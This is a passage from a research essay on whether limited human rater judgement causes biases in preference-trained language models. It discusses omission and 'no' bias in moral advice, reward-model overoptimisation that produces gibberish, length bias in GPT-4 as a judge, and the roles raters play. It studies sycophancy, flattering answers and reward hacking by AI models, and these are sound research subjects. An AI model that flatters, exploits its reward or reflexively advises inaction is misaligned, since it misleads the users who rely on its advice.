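By contrast, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models giving moral advice recommended inaction more often than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

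Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This is good evidence that pretraining alone does not explain the biases, but it comes from one model family. Chatbot training also combines example answers with preference data, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

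In an interview for Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Maier concludes that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees only the answer to one wording cannot know that the model would give the opposite advice under another. The rater lacks information, so more time with the single answer would not help. Limited judgement could therefore help explain why the bias survives training, even if raters did not cause it. Researchers could test this by showing raters both wordings and both answers together.

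Capability may matter as well. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 paired dilemmas, compared with only 13 in the earlier test. Eight models chose inaction under both wordings between 6% and 55% of the time. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model did so less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. If models in a family had similar preference data, the labels alone would not explain such a difference. However, inaction always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for saying "no". Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, which nearly doubled the average rate compared with a random selection.

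Different biases appear to have different origins, and feedback can also reduce some of them. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* found that preference-tuned models tended to show less favouritism towards their own group and less hostility towards others than the corresponding base models. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that, even without human feedback, models can favour options with a higher relative value but a lower absolute value.

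Researchers who compare training on hurried and careful labels could also measure the bias just before that training, to help tell whether it comes from pretraining or from limited judgement. A bias from pretraining would already be present then and would remain similar in both trained models.

### Sound labels, wrong lessons

A reward model can also misjudge new answers after learning from accurate labels, as in the overoptimisation experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

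The first version of Xiao and colleagues' method is a less certain example. When training did not keep OPT-1.3B close to the starting model, it produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was about 2,300, compared with 7 under ordinary RLHF. The researchers suggest that the reward model had not learned to score meaningless text properly.

The same failure could occur even with sensible scores, because there are so many possible texts. The gibberish therefore does not establish that the reward model scored gibberish highly. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. If each meaningless sequence scored 50 points below a good answer, the new method would give it only about 2 × 10^−22 of the good answer's weight, but together these sequences would still outweigh the good answer by a factor of about 10^25.

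Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could closely reproduce the priorities in human labels. On the harmlessness data, the reward models went against unopposed principles 21% to 23% of the time, less often than the human labels did. Language models trained against the reward models changed little, with Llama 3 8B, for instance, going from 66% to 67%. But Buyl and colleagues tested these models by having them choose between two existing answers, and training a model to write better answers does not necessarily make it better at judging them.

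A useful test would be to show the trained model's highest-scoring answers to the same kind of hurried raters who supplied the labels. If the raters reject these answers, the reward model has generalised badly. If they approve and only careful raters object, limited judgement is the better explanation. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people with a time limit approved more of the trained models' answers, although the flawed reading setup complicates that result.

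### Do AI judges like length or content?

AI judges that favour long answers, as human raters often do, may have inherited the preference from people. The extra words may also contain something useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate length from content by changing GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary ones.

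When GPT-4 compared answers in Hu and colleagues' experiments, those repeated three times or filled with broad, unrelated detail lost more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Length alone therefore does not explain GPT-4's choices. Hu and colleagues attribute its preference for longer answers to "information mass", which they measure by how unpredictable the text is. But unpredictable text need not be useful, and obvious padding is easier to reject than a few plausible but unnecessary paragraphs. In one of their examples, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the concise answer.

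The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 learned this preference from people, because it did not compare judges with and without preference training. If a model that had never learned from preference labels favoured longer answers just as much, raters would be an unlikely source of GPT-4's preference. For human raters, the best test is to vary both how much time they have to read and what the extra text contains. If raters favour padding because they read in a hurry, that preference should weaken when they have more time, while a preference for useful detail should remain.

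### Whose standard makes it an error?

Some disputes about deviations are about what raters are supposed to do. The same vote on the Pell Grant can be a mistake, a useful measurement or a legitimate decision, depending on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has.

| Role of the raters | What the 80–20 vote means | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developers' judgement | Raters think the developers would leave the grant out | The developers would include it |
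| Supply evidence about a fact | Most raters think the information does not help applicants | It does help, but most raters know little about low-income applicants |
| Supply evidence about preferences | Most customers do not want to read about it | The sample or the answers misrepresent what customers want |
| Exercise authority | The group has decided to leave it out | The group does not represent the public, or the votes do not reflect members' own views |

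The raters' role also determines which checks make sense. Coyne argues that when raters are extending the developers' judgement, developers can compare the labels with their own answers. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check for that role and for raters who provide factual evidence. Neither check suits raters who represent a divided public, because removing those who disagree would remove the information the developer needs.

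No single role for raters suits every question. Coyne recommends using factual evidence to settle questions about a medication dose, leaving the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly to the developers, and letting a representative group decide whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. If one set of instructions covers all of these, some raters will guess what the company wants while others give their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement between raters, and leaves open whether choosing the wrong role also contributes to sycophancy.

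The question raters are asked could easily explain the deviations. A rater who is asked "Which answer do you prefer?" and picks the flattering one has followed the instruction, even if the developer wanted the accurate one. To find out how often this happens, researchers could ask one group which answer they prefer and another which is more accurate, giving both the same amount of time. If the second group doesn't choose the flattering answer, the first group probably chose it because they were asked for their preference, not because they missed the error.

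Limited judgement still matters even when raters have authority. A representative who only skims a proposal before voting may vote for something they don't want.

### Is it paternalistic to correct people's preferences?

Developers could use the idea of considered preferences to replace people's actual choices with the ones developers think they should have made. Coyne warns that having raters extend the developers' judgement risks "elitism and paternalism", because it leaves decisions to a few people the public did not select. Correcting cognitive biases raises a similar problem. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so anyone who removes biases from a model has to decide which ones to keep.

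The reply is strongest when a choice rests on a factual mistake. A rater who picks the smoother lease summary presumably wants the tenant to know the right notice period, so correcting the label serves the rater's aim. Leaving the label alone would not be neutral, because the developer chose the time limit and questions that helped produce it. The tenant, who had no say in those choices, would suffer the consequences.

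This defence does not cover people who know that an answer flatters them and still prefer it. A developer may have good reasons to train against flattery anyway, such as protecting users from bad decisions, but should then defend this as its own policy instead of attributing it to the raters.

Developers can often tell the two cases apart by showing raters the fact they missed and letting them choose again. If a rater switches to the accurate summary, the new label is still the rater's own choice. If the rater understands the error but keeps the original choice, changing the label means overruling them.
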